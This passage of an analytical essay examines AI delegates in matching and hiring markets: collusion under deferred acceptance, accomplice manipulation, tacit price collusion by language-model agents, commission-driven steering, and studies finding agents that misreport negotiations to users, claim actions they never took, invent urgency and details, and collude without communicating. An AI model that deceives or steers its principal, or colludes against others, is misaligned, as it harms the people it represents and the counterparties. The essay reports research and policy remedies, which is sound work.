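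The advantage of tuning an application largely disappears once everyone does it, but anyone who doesn't is at a disadvantage. Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to a good model a "gate tax" on people who want an AI system to consider them fairly. The tax applies even if the better model is no better at negotiating. Xu and colleagues warn that the favoured style could become entrenched as more applicants adopt it. Pagan and colleagues consider the risk of gaming modest because models' preferences change with each update, but an agent could repeat its tests after every update.

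Employers could keep the model secret or change it often, which would make testing less reliable. They could also give less weight to prose. In Pagan and colleagues' study, adding the CV removed most of the favoured writers' advantage, but those CVs were the same whichever model wrote the letter. If agents rewrote the CVs too, some of the advantage would probably return. All of this could happen without contact between the applicants' agents, though a shared provider might also make deliberate coordination easier.

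## Can agents collude, within a side or across it?

A company whose agents represent many people in the same market could have one person's agent lie to help another person. Strategy-proofness doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that no participant can gain by lying alone. What a group can gain depends on whether its members are proposers, receivers or a mixture.

### A favour that costs nothing

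Dubins and Freedman's theorem covers groups as well as single proposers. Under deferred acceptance, no group of proposers can lie in a way that gets every liar a better partner. Cho (2016), in *Two-Sided Matching Theory*, states a stronger version that covers every matching that is stable for the false lists, so the liars couldn't all gain even if the clearinghouse picked a different stable matching. But the theorem doesn't rule out lies that help some members of the group without hurting the others.

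Suppose a third worker, Dan, and a third firm, Z, join Ana, Ben, X and Y in the market. Everyone prefers any partner to none.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | X | Z |
| Dan | Y | Z | X |
| Firm X | Ben | Ana | Dan |
| Firm Y | Ana | Dan | Ben |
| Firm Z | Ana | Ben | Dan |

The workers propose. Ana applies to X, and Ben and Dan both apply to Y, which keeps Dan and rejects Ben. Ben then applies to X, which drops Ana for him. Ana applies to Y, which drops Dan for her, and Dan ends up at Z. Dan gained nothing by applying to Y, and if he hadn't, Ana and Ben would have gotten their first choices.

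If Dan's delegate puts Z first instead, Dan still gets Z, while Ana gets X and Ben gets Y. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, one of the mechanisms that Hoshino and colleagues tested, makes much the same correction openly in its rules.

Huang's *Cheating by Men in the Gale-Shapley Stable Matching Algorithm* describes the general form of this scheme. Some proposers want to swap partners, and accomplices help by not applying where they would block the swap. Huang proved that this is the only way proposers can lie to help anyone on their side without leaving at least one of the liars worse off.

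But Dan has no reason to help. Choosing at random among several such schemes, in the hope of giving everyone a chance to benefit, doesn't solve this, because Huang showed that every scheme needs at least one accomplice who could not gain from any of them. All the liars can gain on average only if they also risk getting a worse partner.

The result is also fragile. Dan would rather work for Y than for Z, and Y would rather have Dan than Ben, so Dan and Y could undo the scheme by agreeing to match with each other. Every successful scheme by proposers has this weakness. Honest deferred acceptance already gives each proposer the best partner they could have in any stable matching, so a scheme can get them a better one only by making the matching unstable.

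These obstacles matter less to a provider that represents all three workers. It doesn't have to persuade Dan, who may never find out that Y preferred him to Ben. If the provider's software is designed to improve its clients' average result, changing Dan's list is an obvious way to do that. The provider could also make it up to Dan in another market or another year. Huang's results don't cover this possibility because they concern a single matching.

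### Employers that gain together

Receivers can all gain at once. In the market of four, if X lists only Ben and Y lists only Ana, both firms get their first choice when the workers propose. Neither firm could do better by abandoning the scheme, whereas each seller in a price cartel can usually make more money by undercutting the others. The agents for X and Y would therefore need no threats to maintain their scheme. They would not need to exchange messages either if each could predict the other side's preferences well, but bad predictions could leave posts empty.

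Receivers can reorder their preference lists even when a clearinghouse requires complete ones. *Coalitional Permutation Manipulations in the Gale-Shapley Algorithm* (2015) studies groups of universities that do this. In China, universities have formed leagues that hold joint recruitment exams, which could let them manipulate admissions together. The paper gives an example in which the members of a group do worse when each tells the lie that would be best for it alone, so they would have to coordinate.

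Finding a joint lie that makes every member of a group strictly better off is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is weak protection against software agents, because the difficulty concerns only the hardest cases and arises only if every member has to gain. The group could instead choose a lie that helps some members and hurts none, which is easier to find.

### An accomplice on the other side

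Demange, Gale and Sotomayor (1987), in *A Further Note on the Stable Matching Problem*, extended Dubins and Freedman's theorem to groups drawn from both sides. If the workers propose, no group of workers and firms can all get better partners by lying, as long as the result is stable for the submitted lists. Huang (2006), in *Cheating to Get Better Roommates in a Random Stable Matching*, strengthened this result by showing that if every worker in a mixed group gains, at least one firm in it must lose.

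A worker and a firm therefore can't both gain by conspiring. But the worker can lie for the firm's benefit, which is known as accomplice manipulation. Suppose Ana's delegate in the original market of four falsely ranks Y first. Ana and Ben both apply to Y, which keeps Ana, and Ben goes to X. X now has the worker it wanted most, and its own list was honest. Ana and Ben have both lost their first choices, even though Ben's delegate did nothing wrong.

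This is hard to detect because the matching is stable, as it was when Ben's delegate misread his preferences. An investigator who examined X's list would find nothing wrong, whereas a firm that truncates its own list has to leave off someone it was willing to hire.

A participant can help others collude without losing anything. Suppose that Dan, in the earlier market, really does prefer Z to Y. If all the lists are honest, all three workers now get their first choice. If Dan's delegate puts Y first anyway, it sets off the same chain of rejections as before. X gets Ben, Y gets Ana, and Dan still ends up at Z. Dan's delegate can therefore decide whether Ana and Ben or X and Y get their first choices.

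In *Accomplice Manipulation of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm*, Hosseini, Umar and Vaish (2020) call a lie like Dan's "no-regret" and one like Ana's "with-regret". They proved that in both cases the accomplice can do as much for a chosen receiver by moving one name up the list as by any other lie. Such a lie is easy to overlook, and an ordinary computer can find it. The number of steps needed grows with the cube of the market's size, so 1,000 people on each side would require on the order of a billion steps.

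The same researchers later studied two larger schemes in *Two for One & One for All* (Hosseini, Umar and Vaish, 2022). In one, a proposer and a receiver both lie to help the receiver. In the other, a single proposer lies to help the whole receiving side. The table shows whether the best lie of each kind leaves a matching that is stable under people's true preferences.

| Who lies | Who is meant to gain | Is the result stable? |
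|---|---|---|
| A proposer who loses nothing | One receiver | Yes, if the proposer moves only one name |
| A proposer who accepts a worse partner | One receiver | Not always, but every blocking pair includes the liar |
| A receiver, with a proposer who loses nothing | That receiver | Not always |
| A proposer who loses nothing | All the receivers | Yes |

Hosseini and colleagues simulated 1,000 markets of each size, with random preferences and equal numbers on the two sides, to see how often such lies would help. With eight people on each side, 10% of receivers could get a better partner through an accomplice who lost nothing, while 4.2% could do so by lying themselves. The share who could benefit through such an accomplice was more than double the share who could benefit by lying themselves in every size of market tried, up to 40 on each side. In the largest markets, even a randomly chosen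 accomplice who was willing to accept a worse partner helped more on average than the receiver's own best lie.

The larger schemes add less. In markets of up to 20 on each side, Hosseini and colleagues found that a joint lie by a proposer and a receiver could help in roughly 2% more cases than a lie by either alone. A proposer could help the whole receiving side in roughly 10% more cases than a receiver could.

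These simulations make accomplices look more useful than they would be in many real markets, because everyone had to submit a complete list. A receiver who is free to truncate its list can already get its best stable partner. An accomplice who does no worse by lying can't get the receiver anyone better, since the best lie of that kind still produces a stable matching. Where truncation is allowed, the main advantage of such an accomplice is secrecy. Where the two sides are unequal in number, few participants have more than one stable partner, so this kind of accomplice can seldom help.

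Neither limit applies when the accomplice accepts a loss. If X wants Ana more than any other worker and her delegate ranks X first, X will get her, however large the market is and however little she likes X. No human applicant would do this without being paid or deceived, but a delegate could do it without Ana's knowledge.

### One provider on both sides

To use an accomplice, a firm would normally have to learn the other participants' preferences, find a worker whose false list would help it, persuade that worker to lie and trust them to do it. A company that supplies AI agents to both workers and firms already has most of this information and writes the lists itself.

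One company could well end up in that position. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its users. Borrowed agents work smoothly with the platform but may steer people towards what suits its owner. A job site paid by employers, for example, would have a clear motive to favour them. The researchers also expect few companies to supply agents if success requires owning the underlying AI model, because few companies make those models.

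Running both delegates on the same model isn't enough for them to collude. Two copies of a model in separate sessions can't see each other's instructions, so the provider would have to pool its clients' data or give the delegates a common goal.

Software that drafts applicants' lists, and is rewarded when employers are satisfied, could learn to rank certain employers higher without planning any deception. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of how to govern collusion among language models, describes a similar result by Affonso (2026) in consumer markets. Platforms and sellers independently learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents, so consumers lost out without any agreement to harm them.

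### Pay that employers set before the match

A clearinghouse decides who works where, but employers usually set pay before the match, and their agents could set it for them. Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin argued in *Matching and Price Competition* (2006) that setting pay first can lower wages and narrow the differences between them, even if employers don't collude.

Suppose two hospitals each need one doctor, and the two doctors available care only about pay. The better doctor is worth $20,000 a year more than the other to hospital A, and $10,000 more to hospital B. If the hospitals could bargain with each doctor, the better one would earn at least $10,000 more than the other, because B would pay that much extra to get her.

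Now suppose each hospital has to announce one salary before the match and pay it to whoever comes. A hospital that raises its offer might still get the weaker doctor and have to pay him the higher salary, so both hospitals bid cautiously. Neither can settle on a fixed figure, because the other would offer slightly more. When each varies its offer in the way that is best for it, the better doctor gets on average about $5,800 more than the lowest salary a doctor would accept, and the weaker one gets about $1,700 more. The gap between their salaries shrinks from at least $10,000 to about $4,200. The better doctor ends up at B, where she is worth less, a quarter of the time.

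In Bulow and Levin's model, which can include many hospitals, wages fall below any competitive level and profits rise by almost as much, even without any agreement among the hospitals.

American doctors had already made a similar complaint in 2002, when Paul Jung and others sued the Association of American Medical Colleges, the NRMP and a number of hospitals. They alleged that the residency match, together with the sharing of salary information, restrained competition and held down residents' pay. In February 2004 a judge allowed much of the case to proceed. Two months later Congress passed a law stating that running or taking part in the match does not violate antitrust law, and the court then dismissed the case. The law did not legalise agreements between hospitals to fix residents' pay.

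The match itself is probably not the main reason residents earn so little. In 2003, Muriel Niederle and Alvin Roth found that medical fellowships (training for doctors who have finished a residency) paid similarly in specialties with and without a match. In *An Empirical Model of the Medical Match* (2015), Nikhil Agarwal estimated that in any competitive market, residents' salaries would average at least $23,000 less than the value of their work. Good programmes have few places, and doctors will accept lower pay to train at them.

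So the doctors' case is weak evidence that a match lowers wages, but it shows how hard it is to tell collusion from normal market behavior. Hospitals' agents could make this even harder if they learned to keep salaries low without any hospital asking them to.

### Language models that keep prices high

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents set prices. In Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. The researchers told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not exchange messages, and nothing in their instructions suggested cooperation.

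Both agents consistently charged more than competing firms would if they set prices only once. Under one set of instructions, which only repeated that profit was the goal, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. Under another, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices and profits were lower but still above the competitive level. The researchers repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, and the finding held.

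Part of the explanation is that the agents were trying to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues reset the simulations to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent raised its price by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Agents also tended to cut their prices after a rival did, which makes undercutting less attractive.

Mixing models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) ran markets with four sellers for 200 rounds each, using the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek with as little reasoning as possible. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72%, and DeepSeek's model captured 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none because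 its prices drifted above the monopoly price.

Taken together, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the uniform ones. Only the market with one seller from each company was less collusive than the average uniform market. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than uniform markets of the same models, because Gemini started with high prices and kept them high. Claude and DeepSeek profited more from those high prices than Gemini did, because they charged a few cents less.

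Agents can also divide up a market, which is closer to what employers might do with applicants. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two firms each produced two goods. Each firm's agent withdrew from the good that the other firm could make more cheaply, without the agents communicating. Hiring agents might similarly stop pursuing candidates who usually choose a rival, and each employer could then pay its own candidates less.

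Fish and colleagues found much the same pattern in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. An employer offering a wage resembles a bidder more than a seller, so this experiment is somewhat closer to hiring. But none of these experiments had agents set wages, and all of them let agents adjust to each other hundreds of times. Hospitals that revise salaries once a year would take 200 years to complete Lee's 200 rounds. Freelance sites, where employers post jobs all day, would give agents far more chances to adjust.

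Nobody appears to have published a test of collusion among AI agents in a matching mechanism. Hoshino and colleagues didn't test whether several agents would lie together, and they fixed the receivers' rankings, which ruled out collusion on that side. The accomplice results come from mathematics and from simulations that searched for the best lie, so they show what a capable agent could do. It is unknown whether a language model would find Dan's lie, or would submit it if told to help the provider's other clients.

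### What might prevent it

If different companies had to represent workers and firms, no provider could write Ana's list to benefit its own client X. X could still pay Ana's provider to favor X, but that would involve a second company and leave evidence of a deal. This rule would do much less to prevent collusion among employers. Lee's sellers kept prices high even though they used models from rival companies, and X and Y can both gain from short lists without any contact.

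Limits on communication have a similar weakness, since the pricing agents colluded without sending messages. More communication could still make collusion worse. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models colluded by contacting each other. A complete ban would be impractical in hiring, where an applicant's agent has to talk to the employer's. A narrower rule could stop a provider from using one client's preferences when it writes another client's list. That would make schemes like Dan's much harder, because they depend on knowing what everyone else wants.

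Audits could catch some schemes by looking for blocking pairs. Dan and Y form such a pair if he hides his interest in Y to help Ana and Ben, but there is none if he pretends to prefer Y. A clearinghouse could instead ask some applicants to rank employers themselves, then rerun the matching with those lists. This would show which delegates had changed their principals' rankings and who had lost as a result. A single altered list might be a mistake, but it would be suspicious if the changes kept favouring employers that paid the provider.

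Auditors can also test an agent in ways that wouldn't work on a person. Fish and colleagues could return an agent to an earlier moment and change only its notes. An auditor with the same access could keep Ana's instructions fixed, change which employers were the provider's clients, and see whether her list changed. The auditor would need the provider's cooperation or the legal power to demand it.

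Competition law works best when investigators can find an agreement. If a provider told its software to sacrifice some clients for others, investigators would at least have instructions to look for, though the provider might be betraying its clients more than running a cartel. If several employers knowingly adopted the same pay-setting tool because it would keep wages down, their shared understanding could itself be evidence. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that tells companies to treat such an understanding about pricing software as a warning sign.

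The law is much harder to apply when agents learn to collude without anyone intending it. A seller who asks a model whether it will collude may be told no, as GPT-4 told Fish and colleagues. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department nonetheless said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", and that a company needs somebody who understands how its pricing technology works. But if there was no agreement to collude, understanding the software doesn't create one. Blaming whoever raised prices first could also miss the main beneficiaries, since in Lee's markets Gemini raised prices but Claude and DeepSeek gained more.

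Another approach is to penalise collusive results, whatever the agents or their owners intended. *Institutional AI* compared this kind of outside enforcement with a written instruction not to collude, in simulated markets where pairs of firms chose how much to produce. According to Lee's summary, only enforcement reduced collusion. To do the same for wages, a regulator would first have to estimate what employers would have paid without colluding. If Agarwal is right about residents, hospitals could pay them tens of thousands of dollars less than their work is worth even without colluding, so low pay alone would not prove that the hospitals' agents had done anything wrong.

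## Whom does the agent serve, and would its principal notice?

An agent can fail its principal without colluding with anyone. The company that supplies it may earn more from a worse match, the model may be too weak to get a good one, or its training may have taught it to treat any agreement as a success. It may also simply misunderstand what the principal wants. People have long paid human intermediaries, so some of the best evidence on conflicts of interest concerns estate agents.

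### Commission

Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared houses that estate agents sold for clients with houses the agents sold for themselves. After adjusting for observable differences, they found that the agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

Commission can explain this. Suppose an agent keeps 1.5% of the price, and another two weeks of viewings would probably raise it by $10,000. The agent would get only $150 of that, so she has good reason to recommend the current offer. An agent selling her own house keeps the whole $10,000, so she waits. The client can't easily detect the difference, because he never sees the offer that waiting would have brought.

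An AI agent's provider may gain from haste, even though the agent itself has less reason to hurry because its time costs little. If the provider earns a fee whenever a client accepts a job, two quick placements in mediocre jobs pay more than one slow placement in a good job. If a longer search uses more computing power, the provider also saves money by stopping early.

Commission does more harm when some employers pay more than others, because the provider then has a reason to favour those employers. In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) simulated this with a travel agent. A language model that knew the commissions wrote a message recommending each trip, and its messages were compared with a template that gave only the facts. Other models read the messages as customers, and a fixed rule turned their impressions into a yes or no. In 143 borderline cases, the recommendation raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage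 points with one model as the customer and by 3.5 with another, though the smaller effect was clear only in a larger sample. The increase over all trips would presumably be smaller, since few are borderline. The comparison can't separate the effect of commission from that of persuasive writing.

People are easy to steer too. In two experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi et al., 2026), 2,012 participants chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote those books. Most participants didn't notice the steering. Because the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, the result shows what an agent could do for its owner. People would probably choose a job more carefully than an e-book.

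A user who suspects steering can sometimes stop it by asking for a comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) added a request of at most thirty tokens (roughly twenty words) to the user's message. Across ten open models, the share of sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1%, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o it fell from 53% to zero. Asking for a table should also help a job seeker choosing between offers, but the table can't include an employer that the agent never approached.

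### Platforms that profit from longer searches

A dating site that charges by the month or earns money from advertising loses two customers whenever it makes a good match. *(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2025) models a monopoly site that knows how desirable each user is. In every period, the site recommends one person to each user and collects a payment from everyone still searching. Two users leave the site if they accept each other.

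In a simple version of the model, a quarter of the newcomers on each side are popular. A match is worth $400 to each person if both are popular, $200 if only one is, and $100 if neither is. The site charges everyone $50 a month. If it introduced popular people to each other and unpopular people to each other straight away, everyone would leave after a month, having paid $50.

The site can earn more by recommending the wrong people. Suppose it shows popular users another popular person only one month in four, and shows less popular users another less popular person every second month. A popular user who holds out for another popular person expects to pay $200 for a match worth $400. That leaves a gain of $200, the same as from accepting a less popular person now, so holding out is just worthwhile. Less popular users pay $100 on average, which is the full value of their match. The site's income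 per newcomer rises from $50 to $125.

Everyone in this example still ends up with the right kind of partner, so users can't tell from their match that anything went wrong. The only harm is a longer search, which they might easily blame on bad luck. In other versions of the model, some couples also end up in lasting mismatches.

The incentive disappears if the site can charge each person the full value of a match. It would then charge popular users $400 and the rest $100, match them all in the first month, and earn $175 per newcomer. Gieselmann suggests several reasons why sites don't do this. People are reluctant to pay so much at once, and advertising can be more profitable if it earns enough relative to how much it annoys users. Some users also overestimate how desirable they are, so they turn down suitable people and pay for longer than they expected.

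The model doesn't show whether real dating sites behave this way. It leaves out competition, which might draw users away from a site that wastes their time, and assumes that everyone agrees about who is desirable. But a company that rents out job-hunting agents by the month would have the same incentive, because it earns more when a search takes longer. A company that charges for each placement gains from a short search instead, and neither company is paid for the quality of the match.

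### Agents from the platform and agents people bring

A user might avoid a platform's incentives by bringing an outside agent instead of borrowing the platform's "bowling-shoe" agent. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an outside agent can remember its user's preferences and compare offers across sites. Each platform also learns only what the agent shares.

An agent borrowed from the platform costs less to set up and can use the platform's private data, which are unusually valuable in a matching market. A job site may know which employers answer applications, and a dating site knows whom each person has liked, while an outside agent would have to guess. The platform's agent may therefore have both the best information about who would accept Ana and the most reason to steer her.

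Platforms can also slow down or block outside agents. This may be fair, since these agents use data that the platform pays to collect and protect, but it also preserves the platform's chance to steer users. An agent can try to get around a block by imitating a human user or running on the user's own device. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to lead to more litigation and regulation.

Even when people bring their own agent to a platform, a company usually owns it. Shahidi and colleagues expect few consumers to build their own, and think that providers may offer agents free with advertising, bundle them with phones or charge more for better versions. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call the developers, platforms and advertisers who can influence an agent its "shadow principals". They point out that human attention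 to websites is worth less once agents do the browsing, so advertisers may pay agent developers instead. A provider could also wait until people rely on its agent before steering them. So a job seeker needs to know who pays the provider and who can change the agent's instructions, as well as whether the agent belongs to the job site.

### Project Deal

Even a provider with no conflict of interest may supply a weak agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how this affects the people represented, using real participants and goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. The agents then spent a week posting listings, haggling and closing deals on Slack without consulting the people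 they represented.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had answered a survey. Agents in the real market made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then met to exchange the goods.

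| | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is fair to both | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

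The price differences are large for goods with a median price of $12. In one case, the same seller's agent sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when running on Opus and $38 when running on Haiku. The result for the number of deals is more reliable than the result for prices, because Anthropic assigned the models at random. Which deals went through was not random, so Opus might have got better prices partly by finding better opportunities.

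The principals hardly seemed to notice which model represented them. In the survey, participants ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be chance. The sample is too small to show indifference, since it is consistent with anywhere from about 40% to 80% of such people preferring Opus. Some may also have had good reasons to prefer the Haiku result, such as liking what it bought. Still, these participants could compare four results side by side, whereas an ordinary principal sees only one.

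Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to prices or sales, so a principal probably couldn't make up for a weak model with tougher instructions. Agents also invented details about their principals. For example, one that was arranging a day out with its principal's dog claimed to be busy moving house.

Participants liked the service overall, and 46% said they would pay for something like it. But they were volunteers at an AI company, trading with colleagues in a friendly market. They were also trading goods at a price, and sellers of goods rarely care who the buyer is. In a matching market, a weaker agent might lose its principal a job or a partner, and the experiment can't show how often that would happen.

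### Agents that settle too easily

A capable model can also get poor results if it puts too much weight on finishing the task. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash schedule meetings and buy products for users. The models completed nearly every task but often got users substantially less value than they could have. A principal who checked only whether the meeting was in the calendar would not have noticed the loss.

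Training is a plausible cause, although the benchmark doesn't test it. Developers train models to be helpful and finish tasks, so the models may treat a negotiation that ends without a deal as a failure. This could also explain why agents in *Magentic Marketplace* usually took the first proposal they received. In a matching market, a principal is sometimes better off refusing every offer and waiting, but an agent that treats any match as a success would accept a job that its principal should have turned down.

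An agent that tries to please everyone is also a problem when the other side wants something. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests agents that talk to their principal in one channel and, in another, to someone who presses them for information or concessions. The 75 test cases check whether agents leak information and whether they are so guarded that they refuse their own principal's reasonable requests. *Loyal Agents* (2026) argues that earlier research did not consider the principal's gains and secrets together when someone is pressuring the agent. The two are closely linked in a salary negotiation, because an agent that reveals the lowest pay Ana would accept will probably get her no more than that.

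### What changes when the user takes part

Principals in Project Deal had no chance to intervene. Closer supervision seems an obvious remedy, and *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) tested its effects. The study covered 11,200 negotiations with eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba's Qwen family and DeepSeek. The seven games included agreeing on a price for a bicycle or a used car, dividing camping supplies, and setting the pay and length of an engineer's contract.

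In half the runs, both agents had their users' preferences in the prompt and negotiated without consulting them. In the other half, one agent had to ask its user, played by another language model, for those preferences. It could consult the user during the negotiation and needed the user's consent to a deal, but the user couldn't see the messages between the agents.

Agents with a user got payouts 13.7% higher on average. The gain was largest (36%) when the two sides bargained over a single price, and absent in the two games where they divided several kinds of goods. It seems to come from useful advice, since it vanished when the user answered every question with something like "I'll leave it to you" and was about half as large when the user helped only at the start.

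The same agents behaved worse. A language model read the transcripts and looked for six kinds of misconduct:

| | No user | User present |
|---|---|---|
| **Toward the user** | | |
| Misreporting the negotiation | – | 13.0% |
| Claiming to have done something it had not | – | 3.3% |
| Inventing urgency | – | 2.5% |
| Any of these | – | 14.3% |
| **Toward the other side** | | |
| Giving inaccurate information about the negotiation | 1.7% | 3.6% |
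| Inventing urgency | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Bringing in terms outside the negotiation | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Any of these | 2.6% | 5.5% |

The 14.3% partly reflects a new opportunity, since an agent can mislead a user only when one is present. The figure also depends heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved toward its user in half the runs, compared with 16% for Claude Sonnet 5 and under 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Without Haiku, the average would be about 9%.

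The increase in misconduct toward the other side is harder to explain. Negotiations with a user lasted longer, which accounts for only about a third of the increase. The agents also more often presented a flexible preference as a firm condition (17% of runs, up from 3%). In one run, the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

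Agents misled even the passive user in 8.6% of runs, although they got no pressure or advice. One agent promised to make a counteroffer, accepted the offer instead, and then blamed "the system".

Misconduct had almost no correlation with the payout, so a principal couldn't detect it by checking whether the deal was good. The users were simulated, though, and each agent had only one possible partner. In hiring, an agent could invent a rival candidate or falsely say that an employer had lost interest, and its principal would often have no way to check.

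### Why a bad match is harder to notice than a bad price

Someone who pays $65 for a bicycle can look up what similar bicycles cost. There is no such benchmark for a job or a partner, because what matters is how well the match suits one particular person. The principal may also need a year in the job to learn how well it suits them, long after the agent has been paid.

The need for consent makes it harder for a principal to notice that an agent has failed her. If Ana doesn't get an offer from X, X may have preferred someone else, or her agent may have described her badly or never applied. An employer could settle this by giving every rejected applicant an honest reason, but few do. By contrast, a buyer whose agent misses a bargain can at least see the shop's advertised price.

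A single principal also has too little data to judge an agent's quality. Suppose a good agent gets interviews from 10% of its applications and a bad one from 8%. After 50 applications, Ana would expect five interviews from the first and four from the second, but luck alone often changes the number by two. Telling the agents apart reliably would take about 3,200 applications from each. Ana might never notice the difference, though a provider with thousands of clients could notice it quickly.

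Levitt and Syverson could measure the harm from commission because they had records of many sales, including the agents' own. Liu's method of sending the same customer two versions of a message also creates a comparison. Neither method would directly measure how happy Ana would have been at another firm. A researcher could survey many clients a year later and compare agents whose clients were alike at the start, but the provider usually holds the data.

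### What disclosure can do

The simplest rule would require a provider to say who pays it. On a page of search results, a user can skip an item labelled "sponsored". Liu notes that when an agent reduces ten options to one sentence of advice, there is no useful place for such a label. When Salvi and colleagues varied the labelling and told the chatbot to conceal its aim, persuasion still worked much better than putting sponsored books first. A job seeker would learn more from being told that Y pays the provider $3,000 for a hire and X pays nothing, and how the agent would have ranked them without the payments.

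Merely disclosing that AI is involved can drive people away. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 job seekers. Some learned that AI would match them with employers, others that humans would, and a control group heard nothing about who did the matching. Participation was about a quarter lower in the AI group than in either of the others.

Dislike of AI may not be the main reason people stay away. Responses varied with how people expected AI to affect the quality of matches, what information they expected it to use and how many competitors they expected to face. These relationships were strongest among people with scientific or technical backgrounds, who presumably knew more about AI. If those who expected more competition were right, staying away could be sensible, and familiarity with the technology wouldn't bring them back.

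When people leave one side of a matching market, the other side is also worse off. If employers reacted as job seekers did, and a quarter of each side left, only 56% of the possible pairs would remain. A platform therefore has a strong reason to keep quiet about its use of AI, especially if its competitors do. A disclosure rule for every platform would remove the advantage of keeping quiet, though some people might still leave the market altogether. The experiment tested AI that a platform used for matching, so people might react differently to an agent of their own.

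In dating, people seem much keener to send an agent than to hear from one. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 2,617 users of the dating platform Fledge.Love, who saw mock-ups of an agent that would chat with their matches. About 41% were more willing to use such an agent than to talk to someone else's, and 2% had the opposite preference. The largest single group, 36%, rejected both.

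Leshchikova and colleagues then used the answers to estimate what would happen if users met at random. One person would send an agent and the other would engage with it in only 4% to 13% of cases, depending on how the researchers counted people who said "might". Women were less receptive than men. On the stricter count, 8% of women would talk to a man's agent that wrote to them, compared with 13% of men who would talk to a woman's agent.

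In the interest of fairness, a platform could offer agents only to people who would talk to other users' agents. This would exclude about 65% of the likely users and halve the number of successful contacts. Sending agents' messages only to the most receptive quarter of users would raise the share who engage from 12% to 39%. This would respect people's wishes, but the receptive users were often those most frustrated with dating, so a platform could also exploit them.

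These answers come from survey volunteers responding to mock-ups, and the questions about sending and receiving were worded differently. Real behaviour could differ a lot. Still, the survey suggests that the recipient's consent to an agent matters as well as the principal's. Recipients can't refuse to talk to an agent if they can't tell that one is writing, so disclosure protects them even though it makes agents less useful to senders.

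### Duties of loyalty and acting for both sides

Disclosure leaves the principal to deal with the conflict of interest. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, puts more of the burden on the agent. In common-law countries such as the United States, a human agent generally must be loyal to the principal and may not secretly take money from the other side. An agent who does so usually has to hand the money over to the principal, even if the principal can't prove a loss. That rule would be especially useful in a matching market, where a loss is hard to prove.

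Who would owe this duty is less clear when the agent is software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so the program owes Ana nothing. The company that supplies it might, but a court would first have to decide whether the company acts for her or has only sold her a tool. A statute could settle this by imposing the duty on any company whose agents contact or accept partners on someone's behalf. Loyalty would also need limits, since an agent could help Ana by lying to employers at their expense.

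A human agent who represents both sides must usually get informed consent from both. Ticking a box before using an app would be a poor substitute. Ana would need to know whether the provider also works for X, whether X's agent can learn the lowest salary she would accept, and whether the provider earns more if she joins X.

A complete ban on one company acting for both sides would be easier to understand, but it could leave one side with worse agents. If the best provider chose to work for employers, applicants would have to use a weaker one, and Project Deal suggests they would get worse results without noticing. A less restrictive rule would let one company serve both sides if it kept their information separate and earned the same from any match. Regulators would have to be able to inspect the company's systems and contracts, because neither principal could check this alone.

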